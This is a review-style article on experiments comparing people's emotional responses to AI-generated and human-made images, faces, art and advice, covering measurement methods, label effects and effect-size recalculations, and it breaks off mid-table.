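# How AI-Generated Content Affects People's Feelings: The Experimental Evidence

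## How experiments measure feelings and compare sources

Studies measure what people feel when they look at, read, hear or talk with AI-generated content, and usually compare this with what they feel about similar material from a person. The material includes pictures, songs, stories, news items and replies to people in distress. Participants typically rate each item in a series, and some laboratories also record their pupil responses or brain waves.

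In these experiments, feelings can change because of the content itself or because of what people believe about its source. A generated photograph of a funeral may be sadder or less moving than a real one, and a reader who learns that a machine wrote a message of sympathy may respond differently to the same words. Studies of the two causes can seem to contradict each other when they don't. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, viewers who saw no labels preferred AI-made artworks to similar paintings by people, whereas earlier research, which had mostly tested labels, had largely found a bias against AI art. People can prefer the AI pictures and still give lower ratings to anything labeled as AI-made.

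### Valence, arousal and the manikin

Affect is what a person feels at a given time, including moods and short-lived emotions. Psychologists commonly describe it on two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Terror and delight differ greatly in valence but are both high in arousal, while contentment is pleasant and low in arousal.

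Most picture studies measure valence and arousal with the Self-Assessment Manikin, which Bradley and Lang compared in *Measuring emotion* (1994) with an older questionnaire that needed 18 ratings. The manikin has a row of five cartoon figures for each dimension. Participants mark a figure or the gap between two figures, giving a nine-point scale. The valence row runs from a frowning figure (1) to a smiling one (9), and the arousal row runs from a sleepy figure (1) to an excited, wide-eyed one (9). Studies often leave out a third row, for dominance.

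The scores in *Read My Face* are typical and help in judging later results. Its 43 participants gave pleasant pictures an average valence of 6.6, neutral ones 5.0 and unpleasant ones 2.5. Average arousal was 4.6 for pleasant pictures, 2.0 for neutral ones and 5.8 for unpleasant ones. A half-point difference in valence between an AI picture and a photograph is therefore small compared with the roughly four-point difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures.

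Old ratings are a poor baseline, though. In *The Affective Slider*, Betella and Verschure (2016) had 153 people rate photographs from the International Affective Picture System, the standard library of emotional pictures. Their valence ratings correlated strongly with the library's published norms (0.9), but their arousal ratings correlated only moderately (0.58). For the 204 pictures with the highest published arousal, the average arousal rating had dropped from 6.48 to 5.82. Betella and Verschure attribute the drop to desensitisation through the media, but a different mix of participants could also have contributed. Experimenters who compare new ratings of AI pictures with the published norms for photographs may therefore mistake a change in audiences for an effect of AI, so the same people should rate both sets.

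### What pupils and brain waves add

Another weakness of ratings is that participants who read a "Made with AI" label can guess what the experimenter is testing and answer accordingly. Psychologists call this problem demand characteristics. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) give it as one reason to record brain activity and gaze while people look at a face, instead of relying on what they report afterwards.

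Pupils widen when arousal rises. In *The pupil's response to affective pictures*, Snowden, O'Farrell and colleagues (2016) found wider pupils after fearful images than after neutral ones matched for brightness, contrast, colour and complexity. But pupils also react to light and mental effort, and *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* lists age, lack of sleep and caffeine as further influences. A small change of set-up can also hide the effect. In *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the expected pupil pattern for AI pictures only after they replaced a black background with grey and showed the pictures larger and for longer.

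The late positive potential is a slow brain wave, measured at the scalp, that is larger for emotional than for neutral pictures. It begins about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, and researchers often average it between 400 and 800 milliseconds. It rises for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, so it does not measure valence.

The brain wave is not a pure measure of arousal either. Sambuco, Versace and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation or dual task*, asked 107 people to look at emotional pictures normally, to intensify their feelings or to dampen them. Their ratings changed as instructed, but the brain wave shrank under both instructions to change their feelings. How much a person's ratings changed was almost unrelated to how much their brain wave changed (a correlation of 0.06). Sambuco and colleagues conclude that the instructions acted as an extra mental task that drew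 attention from the picture. Viewers who see an AI label may also take on an extra task if they start looking for errors such as a sixth finger, and this might shrink the wave with no loss of feeling.

The size of this wave also varies greatly from person to person. In *Approach-avoidance activation without anterior asymmetry*, overall differences between participants accounted for 46.5% of the variation in the late positive potential, while picture category accounted for only 13%, compared with 83% of the variation in valence ratings. Showing AI-made and human-made pictures to the same people is therefore much more reliable than comparing two small groups.

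### Felt emotion, perceived emotion and appraisal

The phrase "emotional response" covers three different measurements. Felt emotion is the emotion people report or show after exposure to the material. Perceived emotion is the emotion they see in the material or in a depicted face, whether or not they feel it. Appraisal of the material is a rating of qualities such as how "moving", "engaging" or "empathic" it is.

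Music researchers have studied the gap between felt and perceived emotion for decades. Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, reviewed 19 experiments and found that listeners often rated their own emotion the same as or lower than the emotion they heard in the piece. In *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, listeners felt less gloom, and more romantic and cheerful emotion, than they heard in sad music. So a finding that AI music "conveys sadness" is weak evidence that it makes listeners sad.

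When people rate pictures, they may also report what they know instead of what they feel. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women*, give the example of a person who knows that an amusement park is a happy place but feels little on seeing a photograph of one. They had one group of women rate their feelings and another rate how positive or negative the picture content was, before and after twelve further viewings. Ratings of feeling fell, but ratings of content did not change reliably. The wording of a question determines which of the two it measures, and one questionnaire can contain both. Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional stimuli*, measured valence with the prompt "This image is…" and arousal with "My reaction to this image is…". The first prompt calls for an appraisal of the image and the second for a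 report of a feeling, although both used the manikin.

Readers can judge a poem to be moving without a lasting change in their own mood. For example, a reader might rate her mood 6 out of 9, read three lines about a refugee looking for a place to bury a child, and rate the poem 6 out of 7 for "moving". A minute later, she might rate her mood 6 again. These answers are consistent, because she could have recognised the poem's force, perhaps with a brief pang, and then returned to her earlier mood. The valence scale could also miss the pang itself. In *Full throttle*, readers who were more moved by a poem reported both more joy and more sadness, which pull a single pleasant-to-unpleasant score in opposite directions.

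Questionnaires can mix questions about the reader's feelings with questions about the text. Chaudhuri and Bhattacharya (2025), in *An EEG Dataset on Aesthetic and Creative Judgments of Brief Structured Poetry*, asked "How moved are you?" after each of 210 texts, alongside four questions about the poem's appeal, imagery, originality and creativity. Because the other questions are about the poem, readers probably answered this one partly as a judgment of the poem too. Detecting a change in mood requires a separate measure, which the study took before and after the session.

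### Crossing the actual source with the stated source

Experimenters have to vary both content and belief to separate their effects. The actual source is the person or AI that made the item. The stated source is the one the experimenter tells participants made it, truly or falsely. Crossing the two gives four conditions. The averages below are invented examples of the valence people report on the nine-point manikin after reading a short message.

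| Invented averages | Stated source: person | Stated source: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual source: person | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Actual source: AI | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The content effect is the difference between the row averages. The AI-made messages average (6.6 + 5.8) / 2 = 6.2 and the human-made ones (6.0 + 5.6) / 2 = 5.8, so the AI's wording raises valence by 0.4. The label effect is the change that the stated source causes when the material stays the same. It is the difference between the column averages, 5.7 − 6.3 = −0.6. The interaction is how much one effect depends on the other. Here the AI label lowers valence by 0.4 for human-made messages and by 0.8 for AI-made ones, so the interaction is −0.4.

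Many label experiments, including the nine empathy studies by Rubin and colleagues, use only one row of the table. An experimenter who used only the top row would find a label effect of −0.4 but learn nothing about how well the AI writes, because that row contains no AI-written messages. The experimenter would also miss that the penalty doubles when the AI did write the message. When an experiment leaves out the labels, participants guess at the source. As Mitrevska and colleagues point out, researchers then cannot separate the effect of the material from the effect of what viewers think it is.

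Honest labels don't solve this, because they leave only the top-left and bottom-right cells, 6.0 and 5.8. The difference of −0.2 combines the effect of the writing (+0.4) with the effect of the label (−0.6). It is a fair estimate of what happens when AI content circulates with accurate labels, but not of the effect of the writing alone, which is positive.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports a full table of this kind for relationship advice, which participants rated from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Human-written advice averaged 3.64 when labelled as human and 3.52 when labelled as AI, while advice from the language model GPT-4 averaged 4.13 and 3.91. The actual source had a clear effect on ratings, but the effect of the label and the interaction between source and label did not reach the study's threshold for significance. Participants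 rated the advice as onlookers, since none of them was facing the break-up it addressed.

Participants may also forget or doubt the source they are given. Festor and colleagues removed 288 of their 931 participants for failing to recall what the instructions had said about authorship. This left 218 people under the human label, 268 under the AI label and 155 with no label. If the groups began at about the same size, some lost more people than others, so random assignment no longer fully guarantees that the groups are alike. Other participants remember the label but doubt it. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), some suspected AI behind "human" comments that seemed too polished, while others took typos in "AI" comments as signs of a human author. Such doubt will usually make the measured effect of a label smaller than the effect of believing it.

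### Effect sizes, people and pictures

Different studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into common units. One of these is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of the scores. In the advice experiment, the AI texts averaged 4.02 across all labels (standard deviation 0.95) and the human texts averaged 3.58 (standard deviation 1.20). The difference is 0.44 and the combined standard deviation is about 1.08, so d = 0.44 / 1.08 = 0.41. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

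When every participant rates every item, the effect size d can vary with the measure of spread used to calculate it. *Read My Face* reports a d of 3.59 for pleasant against unpleasant pictures, which appears to be the average difference between the two categories divided by the spread of participants' individual differences. Dividing by the spread of the scores themselves would give about 5.7 from the same data.

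The effect size r uses the same scale as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For a predicted pattern, such as "emotional pictures above neutral ones", researchers can compute r from the test statistic F and the error degrees of freedom (df): r = √(F / (F + df)). F compares the variation that fits the pattern with the leftover noise, and df grows with the amount of data. If F = 16 and df = 48, then r = √(16 / 64) = 0.5. Because r and d use different scales, their values can't be compared directly. For two groups of equal size, an r of 0.5 corresponds to a d of about 1.15, and the d of 0.41 above corresponds to an r of about 0.20.

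Every effect size also depends on whether the analyst treats people or pictures as the unit of analysis. If a thousand people rate one AI picture and one photograph, the result is strong evidence of how people respond to those two images but almost no evidence about AI pictures in general, since the experimenter may have picked a dull photograph. Treating people as the unit tests whether the difference would recur with new participants, while treating pictures as the unit tests whether it would recur with new pictures. Festor and colleagues, who studied texts, modelled both people and texts. Their test of the content effect had about 101 error degrees of freedom, close to the 100 texts, and their test of the label effect had about 627, close to the 641 people.

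In a set of matched pairs, each human-made item has an AI-made partner built to show or say the same thing. An analyst can correlate the average ratings of the human-made items with those of their partners. A high correlation means that the two sets fall in a similar order, so the most upsetting photographs tend to have the most upsetting AI copies. It doesn't mean that the ratings are equally high, because the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every AI picture scored exactly one point lower than its partner.

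### Which human?

Experiments compare AI output with different kinds of human content, such as a professional's best work, an amateur's quick attempt or a stock photograph, and a result against one does not carry over to the others. In the experiment by Festor and colleagues, the human advice came from study participants asked to write a few lines to a friend, so GPT-4 outdid lay writers, not counsellors. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* compares AI with experts, which is a harder test. Chaudhuri and Bhattacharya favoured the human side by comparing prize-winning haiku with control texts that they had adapted from AI output and deliberately kept flat. The haiku scored 4.16 out of 7 for being moved and the controls 2.73, but this difference does not show what an AI can do when someone asks it for a poem.

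Matched pairs reduce the problem by holding the subject constant. But when researchers generate a picture from a description of an existing photograph, as Gilbert and colleagues did, they give the AI a scene that people had already chosen for its emotional force. The comparison then tests how well the AI renders a scene, but not whether it would have come up with an equally moving one.

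## Generated photographs and scenes

People give AI-generated scenes almost the same ratings as photographs of the same subjects, whether the scene shows an injury, a romantic couple or an ordinary object. Their brain activity differs less between emotional and neutral pictures when the pictures are AI-generated, partly because neutral AI pictures produce a larger brain response than neutral photographs. In a larger comparison that used newer image models, AI pictures produced slightly more of some pleasant emotions than photographs did, and slightly less anger, disgust and sadness.

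### Matched pairs of photographs and AI pictures

Gilbert and colleagues began with pictures that psychologists already use to provoke emotion, from the International Affective Picture System and similar sets. The pleasant pictures showed victorious athletes, appealing animals and romance. The neutral ones included landscapes and objects, and the unpleasant ones showed injuries, threatening people or animals, and disgusting scenes. The researchers then used AI to generate a matching image for each original from a written description of it.

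The researchers ran the experiment in two rounds with different viewers. The first round had 61 viewers and 60 pairs of pictures, each pairing an original with a generated counterpart. The language model GPT-4 turned keywords about each original into a prompt, and the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced a picture from the prompt. The researchers checked the generated pictures for realism by hand. Each picture appeared twice, for one second at a time, and viewers rated it straight away.

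The second round had 48 people and 120 pairs. A captioning program described each original, the researchers wrote prompts from the captions, and another image model, Stable Cascade, made the pictures. Viewers saw each picture once, for two seconds, and rated the whole set at the end. In both rounds the researchers standardised brightness and showed AI pictures and originals in random order. They did not tell viewers where the pictures came from, so the results reflect the pictures' content rather than the effect of a label. The viewers were mostly students, and their average age was 19.

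The table gives the effect size r for the expected emotional pattern in each set. For valence, the expected pattern is a straight line from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant. For the other measures, pleasant and unpleasant pictures should both differ from neutral ones. Alpha power is the strength of a brain rhythm of about 8 to 13 cycles per second, which drops more when people look at emotional pictures than at neutral ones. The last column shows the correlation between average responses to the originals and to their AI counterparts.

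| Measure | Round 1: originals | Round 1: AI | Round 2: originals | Round 2: AI | Correlation across pairs (rounds 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence rating | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| Arousal rating | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85, 0.82 |
| Late positive potential | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.54, 0.56 |
| Alpha power | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42, 0.26 |
| Pupil width | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27, 0.44 |

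Ratings separated the three categories about equally well in both sets, and the most upsetting originals tended to have the most upsetting AI counterparts. But across all categories, viewers' average ratings of AI pictures and originals differed reliably for both valence (F = 56.3) and arousal (F = 171.3). With 106 error degrees of freedom, these correspond to r values of about 0.59 and 0.79. Such values mean that the difference was consistent from viewer to viewer, but not necessarily large, because a shift of a fraction of a point can produce a high r if nearly everyone shows it.

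The late positive potential showed the expected pattern for AI pictures too, but more weakly than for originals in both rounds. The published r values are uncertain because they don't match the article's other statistics. For the originals in round one, the article gives F = 56.0 with 90 error degrees of freedom, which makes r = √(56 / 146) = 0.62, not 0.74. The published 0.74 requires 45 degrees of freedom, which is the number of people with usable brain recordings. The other measures have the same mismatch. With the published degrees of freedom, r for the late positive potential is 0.39 for AI pictures and 0.62 for originals in round one, and 0.49 and 0.67 in round two, so the effect is still weaker for AI pictures.

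The correlations across pairs were also lower for brain waves (about 0.55) than for ratings. Some of that gap is probably noise, because brain recordings vary from one viewing to the next. Even two showings of the same photographs would not correlate perfectly, and without knowing how closely they would correlate, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the AI pictures.

### Why neutral pictures matter

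Gilbert and colleagues found in both rounds that neutral AI pictures produced a larger late positive potential than neutral originals. This higher baseline shrinks the gap between emotional and neutral pictures even if the response to emotional pictures stays the same, so the weaker brain-wave pattern does not necessarily mean that emotional AI pictures affected viewers less.

The test adds the average responses to pleasant and unpleasant pictures and subtracts twice the average response to neutral ones, so a larger response to neutral AI pictures reduces the measured emotional effect. To use invented numbers, suppose pleasant and unpleasant pictures each produce a wave of 6 microvolts, whether they are photographs or AI pictures, while neutral photographs produce 2 and neutral AI pictures produce 3. The effect is then 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 for photographs and 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 for AI pictures, which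 is a quarter smaller even though the emotional pictures of both kinds produced the same response.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the neutral AI pictures were more engaging or salient, and they recommend comparing what the two neutral sets depict. Alternatively, viewers may have noticed something odd, such as a misshapen object, and looked harder. An oddity might matter more in a dull scene than in a picture of a wound, which already holds attention. The experiment did not measure how realistic the pictures seemed, so it can't test this idea.

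### Pupils and brain scans

In round one, the originals produced a pupil effect and the AI pictures did not, although both were shown small and briefly on a black background. Those conditions therefore can't fully explain the AI pictures' result. The AI pictures may have had a weaker effect that only a better set-up could detect. But round two also used a different image model and twice as many pairs, so the improvement could have come from better pictures as well as better measurement.

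Three members of the same team have since used a brain scanner to compare people's responses to the two kinds of picture. *Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from 28 people who saw 60 standard photographs and 60 matching AI pictures. Both sets activated higher visual areas and regions involved in emotion, including the insula. The researchers also trained a program to recognise from activity in the visual cortex whether a person was looking at a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photograph. It could also classify responses to the AI pictures, and training on those responses allowed the program to classify responses to photographs.

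This suggests that the two sets produce similar brain activity, but they may not produce equal feeling. Each AI picture shared its subject with a photograph, so the program could have relied partly on shapes and layouts common to each pair. This is a particular concern in the early visual cortex, which responds strongly to such features.

### Newer image models and specific emotions

Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Cascade are well behind current image models. The best comparison using newer models comes from Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*. They chose images that had provoked strong reactions in earlier studies, had ChatGPT 4o describe them, and fed the descriptions to the image generators Midjourney and Freepik. They often repaired the results, such as by correcting hands or removing a second medal from a winner's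 neck. The finding therefore applies to AI pictures that people have selected and edited, rather than to a model's first output.

In the first of the six studies, 589 people from 38 countries each rated 12 database images and 12 AI pictures. For each picture, they reported how strongly they felt each of 12 states, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Ratings of the emotion a picture was meant to produce averaged 4.75 for AI pictures and 4.67 for database images, a very small difference (d = 0.03).

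That simple comparison puts the difference at 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Behnke and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences among pictures as well as among people, which gave an estimate of 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.28. This wider interval is the better guide to what would happen with a new set of pictures. It is consistent with a small advantage for either kind of picture, but not a large one. In the same model, AI pictures were slightly more arousing, by 0.12 points.

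The results differed between emotions, which the overall average does not show. To judge whether these differences are big enough to matter, Behnke and colleagues estimated the smallest difference that people notice. After rating the pictures, participants saw pairs side by side and said whether one picture had affected them much more, slightly more or no more than the other. When they answered "slightly more", their earlier ratings of the two pictures differed by an average of 0.32 points on the intended emotion. The table compares the results for eight of the twelve categories with the smallest noticeable difference for each.

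| Intended emotion | AI pictures | Database images | Difference | Smallest noticed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 5.08 | 4.53 | +0.55 | 0.42 |
| Awe | 4.97 | 4.59 | +0.38 | 0.32 |
| Nurturant love | 4.70 | 4.39 | +0.31 | 0.31 |
| Attachment love | 3.73 | 3.52 | +0.21 | 0.20 |
| Fear | 4.76 | 4.66 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Sadness | 4.96 | 5.17 | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| Anger | 4.80 | 5.06 | −0.26 | 0.41 |
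| Disgust | 5.10 | 5.39 | −0.28 | 0.45 |

The advantage of AI pictures for amusement and awe was large enough for people to notice, but their disadvantage for sadness, anger and disgust was not. The differences for the four categories left out of the table also fell below their thresholds. These results for single emotions are less secure than the overall average because the study tested only about eight database images per category, 96 in total. A few weak photographs could account for the lead in amusement. Existing databases contain fewer good pleasant pictures than unpleasant ones, and many of their photographs look dated, so the pleasant AI pictures had weaker competition. The researchers also noticed that the generators made nearly every face highly attractive, which may have helped the pleasant scenes.

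The weaker results for unpleasant emotions seem to come more from company policy than from technical limits. Content filters blocked visible injuries and violence, and at first even moderate scenes such as street fights. By the end of the project in August 2025, less restrictive models could make such pictures. Seedream, for example, allowed realistic disgusting images that Midjourney and Google's Imagen restricted. In the last study, new disgust pictures received average ratings between 5.30 and 5.72, depending on the age of the person shown. Database images in the first study averaged a similar 5.39, although different people rated them.

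The later studies added pictures from Imagen 4, Seedream, FLUX.1 and OpenAI's image generator, but compared AI pictures only with each other, so they can't show whether the newest of these models surpass photographs. They also tested tailoring pictures to the viewer, which a fixed set of photographs can't easily offer. When Behnke and colleagues adapted pictures to the viewer's part of the world, the intended emotion averaged 4.70, compared with 4.61 for pictures adapted to another region, a difference well below what people notice.

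### Generated scenes without matching photographs

Researchers can also invent scenes instead of copying them. Chiu and colleagues needed pictures that combined two of four subjects (people, animals, trees and vehicles), and it is hard to find enough of these in existing databases. Their negative scenes included a car hitting a person and a fallen tree trapping an animal. A typical neutral scene was a man asleep under a tree. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.6, Adobe Firefly and Leonardo.Ai, and kept some that looked obviously artificial.

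In the first study, 65 people rated 160 pictures they had already seen during another task. In the second, two groups of 43 and 38 people each rated half of a set of 200 pictures they had not seen before. The two studies had similar results. In the first, negative pictures averaged 2.54 for valence and 5.14 for arousal on the nine-point manikin scale, and neutral pictures averaged 5.81 and 3.78. The arousal difference is the better evidence of feeling, because participants rated the valence of the image rather than of their own feelings.

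The ratings also reproduced part of the curve found with standard photographs, where arousal is lowest for neutral pictures and rises as pictures become more pleasant or more unpleasant. Among the negative AI pictures, more unpleasant pictures tended to be more arousing, with a correlation of −0.72 between valence and arousal. Across all 160 pictures, a curve explained 77% of the variation in average arousal, compared with 44% for a straight line. Chiu and colleagues did not generate pleasant pictures, so they could not test whether arousal also rises for pleasant ones.

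Participants did not rate comparable photographs, so the claim that AI pictures match standard ones rests on published norms from other people. Betella and Verschure's results suggest that such norms can be out of date, especially for arousal. The neutral AI pictures also seem more arousing than neutral photographs in some other experiments. Their average arousal ratings ranged from 3.2 to 3.8 across the three groups, while neutral photographs averaged 2.0 in *Read My Face*. The higher arousal might be related to the large brain response that Gilbert and colleagues found for neutral AI pictures, but the participants, instructions and picture content all differed. Chiu and colleagues suspect that the many negative pictures made some neutral ones seem pleasant by contrast.

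Most of the negative pictures came from Stable Diffusion and Leonardo.Ai, and most of the neutral ones from Firefly. Differences in style between these models could have widened the gap in ratings, but a gap of more than three points is probably mostly due to the accidents and injuries shown.

#### Recomputing the effect size

The article gives a Cohen's d of 0.66 for the valence difference in the first study and calls it medium. That can't be right. The averages differ by 5.81 − 2.54 = 3.27 points, and the standard deviations are 0.58 for negative pictures and 0.74 for neutral ones. Since there were 80 pictures of each kind, the combined standard deviation is

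√((0.58² + 0.74²) / 2) = √0.442 ≈ 0.66.

So the figure in the article appears to be the standard deviation itself. The correct effect size is

d = 3.27 / 0.66 ≈ 4.9.

The test statistic t can be used to check this. With two groups of 80, d equals t multiplied by 0.158 (the square root of 2/80). The article reports t = −30.94, so the magnitude of d is again about 4.9. A d of 0.66 would have given a t of only about 4. The same correction raises the valence effects in the second study from 0.63 and 0.70 to about 4.7 and 4.4, and the arousal effect in the first study from 0.63 to 2.1.

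The d of 4.9 is enormous partly because each of the 160 scores is a picture's average across participants, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same difference of 3.27 would give a d of about 1.6. The 4.9 therefore can't be compared with the d of 0.03 from Behnke and colleagues, who used the spread of individual ratings. The 4.9 is also for negative versus neutral AI pictures, while the 0.03 is for AI pictures versus photographs.

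### Adding generated images to expressive writing

*Exploring the use of AI text-to-image generation to downregulate negative emotions* (Azuaje, Liew and colleagues, 2023) tested whether generated images could improve people's mood. The researchers built a writing tool called StoryWriter that turned each sentence of a user's story into a picture, which they hoped would be a pleasant distraction. The image model, DM-GAN, came from an earlier generation than the models above, and its pictures were often blurry or distorted.

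The experiment had 388 participants. Most first wrote about a time they had felt anxious, sad or stressed, while 93 wrote about an everyday routine. Participants then rated their emotions from 1 to 7, wrote the opening of an invented story for at least three minutes, and rated their emotions again. About half used StoryWriter, and the rest used the same tool without pictures.

Among people who had recalled something upsetting, anger fell by 0.72 points with pictures and 0.23 without (d = 0.36). Sadness fell by 1.24 points with pictures and 0.62 without (d = 0.38). Anxiety fell by 0.61 points with pictures and 0.46 without, and stress fell by 0.76 with pictures and 0.59 without, but neither difference was reliable.

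Azuaje and colleagues found no significant overall effect of the pictures on anger or sadness, and no significant evidence that the pictures were more helpful to people who were upset than to others. The benefits for these emotions appeared only in comparisons between particular groups, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. People with pictures also spent about 70% more time on the task and wrote about 29% more. The extra writing could have improved their mood whatever the pictures looked like.

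A follow-up with 54 users supports that explanation. When users ranked what had influenced their current emotions, 22 put the writing process first and four put the images first. Of the 31 who used adjectives to describe the images, 15 chose words such as "scary", "unsettling" or "creepy", and some users avoided looking at them. The study is poor evidence that generated images relieve distress, and its images were too crude to show how better ones might affect people.

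### Generated faces

Studies of generated faces have mostly measured the emotions viewers perceive, not what they feel. In *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024) showed 93 people short clips of faces turning angry, fearful, happy or sad. Some clips were real videos, some were deepfakes, in which software gave one person's face the movements of another, and some were morphs, which blend a neutral photograph into an emotional one. The information given to participants did not mention manipulated clips. Participants judged the expressions in deepfakes and real videos to be similarly intense and genuine, but they judged morphs of all four emotions to be less intense than the real videos.

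Still faces can also show clear emotions. In Hareli and David (2026), *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, 606 people each saw one of 72 faces made with the image model Flux.1-dev. In a second study, another 736 people each saw one of 96 faces. Participants rated happy faces as the happiest, sad faces as the saddest, and so on. Selection partly explains this result, because Hareli and David adjusted each face until recognition software gave the intended emotion a likelihood of at least 95%.

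The researchers also asked participants whether each face belonged to a real person, on a scale from 0 (definitely real) to 6 (definitely AI-generated). Group averages ranged from 1.87 to 3.25, near or below the midpoint of 3, which meant "can't decide". Participants had been told that the pictures were a mix of real and AI-made faces, but every face they rated was AI-made. The ratings show that the faces were convincing, but without real faces for comparison, they don't measure how well people can tell the two apart.

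## Generated art, music and video advertisements

People report emotions even when looking at patterns that a computer drew from random numbers, so a work can move us even if its maker felt nothing, contrary to a common objection to AI art. It is more plausible that people feel less when they believe that no feeling person made the work. Experiments with pictures and advertisements give this some support, although believing that a machine made a picture lowers people's opinion of it more clearly than it lowers their own emotion.

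### Random patterns and human designs

In *Does an emotional connection to art really require a human artist?*, Demmer, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) showed 48 people abstract black-and-white works. Human artists had made some of them to convey emotion, and a computer had generated the others, which looked similar, from random numbers. Before each work, the researchers told viewers that a person or a computer had made it. This was true half the time, so works from each source appeared under both labels. According to the University of Vienna's *People Experience Emotions with Computer-Generated Art*, viewers reported what they felt, what they thought the work was meant to make people feel, and what they thought the artist had felt while making it.

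Viewers almost always reported some emotion and saw some intention behind the work, whichever source the researchers named. The emotion may often have been faint, since asking people about their feelings encourages them to find one. But if a work could move people only when its maker had felt something, most viewers should have reported no emotion in response to the random patterns.

The human works produced stronger emotions, even when viewers believed a computer had made them. The artists' feelings may somehow have come through, but a simpler explanation is that the artists were trying to affect viewers and the computer was not. A designer can use jagged lines to suggest anger without being angry. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a third set of works, made by artists who aimed for the same effects while feeling nothing in particular.

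Earlier research also suggests that viewers can detect human design without sharing the artist's feelings. *Art or Algorithm?* (Fasan, 2022) describes experiments in which people could tell professional abstract paintings from similar ones by children or animals, even when the labels were wrong. They judged the professional works better but did not like them significantly more. Pigeons have also learned to tell professional abstract art from children's art, presumably from visible patterns alone.

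The result is also weak evidence about today's AI art. Demmer and colleagues avoided AI trained on pictures made by people because they wanted images free of human influence. Today's image generators learn from huge numbers of such pictures, so they can reproduce the compositions and colours that people use to create a mood. PsyPost's *People ascribe intentions and emotions to both human and AI made art* (2023) also notes that the sample was very small and the works were simple.

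### AI paintings without labels

The human advantage can reverse when the images come from a real AI generator. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (Grassini and Koivisto, 2024), 201 people rated unlabelled human and AI images in five styles: cubism, expressionism, impressionism, Japanese art and abstract art. The AI images averaged 52.2 for positive emotion and the human ones 42.3. Viewers couldn't tell which were which. They thought the AI images slightly more likely to be human, rating them 41.7 and the human images 43.3 on a scale from 0 (most likely human) to 100 (most likely AI).

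The article gives a d of 1.42 for positive emotion, based on the spread of participants' individual differences. The spread of the scores themselves gives

d = (52.2 − 42.3) / √((13.4² + 13.7²) / 2) = 9.9 / 13.55 ≈ 0.73.

That is still a fairly large effect, but Grassini and Koivisto warn that it applies only to their set of images. When Behnke and colleagues compared AI scenes with matching database images, the average difference in intended emotion was close to zero. It's also not entirely clear what the 2024 ratings measured, because the article's summary calls them "perceived positive emotion" while the results section describes emotion that the images "evoked".

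The same viewers gave lower ratings to images they suspected were AI-made, whatever the true source. Positive emotion fell by 3.84 points for each step up in suspicion (apparently one standard deviation). Grassini and Koivisto did not control what viewers believed, so the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Suspicion might spoil the experience, or people who find a picture cold may conclude that a machine made it.

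The link between suspecting that a machine made the work and positive emotion was almost the same at every level of empathy, although Grassini and Koivisto had predicted a stronger bias among empathic people. The slope differed by −0.01 points for more empathic people (95% confidence interval −0.48 to 0.46). This counts against the idea that viewers miss an emotional bond with the artist, because in that case suspicion should reduce positive emotion most in the most empathic people.

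### Changing only the label

To test whether belief causes the lower ratings, researchers have to assign the labels at random. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments that did this. In the first, 119 people each rated 28 images, half labeled as human-made and half as AI-made. The AI label lowered ratings of how "emotional" an image was by 0.12 points (d = 0.27). It had a larger effect on ratings of skill (d = 0.48) and of how expensive the image seemed (d = 0.57). All of these ratings describe the image, so the lower "emotional" rating does not show that viewers felt less.

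Part of the gap probably arose because participants saw both labels. In a second experiment, with 415 people, no one saw both AI-labelled and human-labelled images. The AI label still lowered ratings of skill and expense, but many of the other differences were no longer significant. However, the comparison group saw unlabelled images, and some of those viewers may have suspected AI, which would also shrink the gap.

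In a third experiment, with 405 people, participants rated a painting labeled as human-made higher on aesthetic qualities if they had just seen one labeled as AI-made than if they had just seen another labeled as human-made. Showing viewers both labels can therefore widen the gap by raising ratings of human-labeled work as well as by lowering ratings of AI-labeled work.

#### Religious pictures and eye movements

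*Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* (Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 students at the University of Notre Dame looked at 24 pictures of Bible stories for ten seconds each while the researchers recorded their eye movements. The image model DALL-E 2 had made all the pictures. The researchers told half the participants this and told the other half that students on a course called "Picturing the Bible" had made them. They chose religious art because people don't expect a machine to have faith. Since 80 of the 92 participants were also Christian, the label may have a larger effect here than it would for art in general.

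After seeing all the pictures, students rated the whole set from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, the effect sizes printed in the article, and the corrected effect sizes.

| Score | Told "human" | Told "AI" | t(90) | Printed d | Corrected d |
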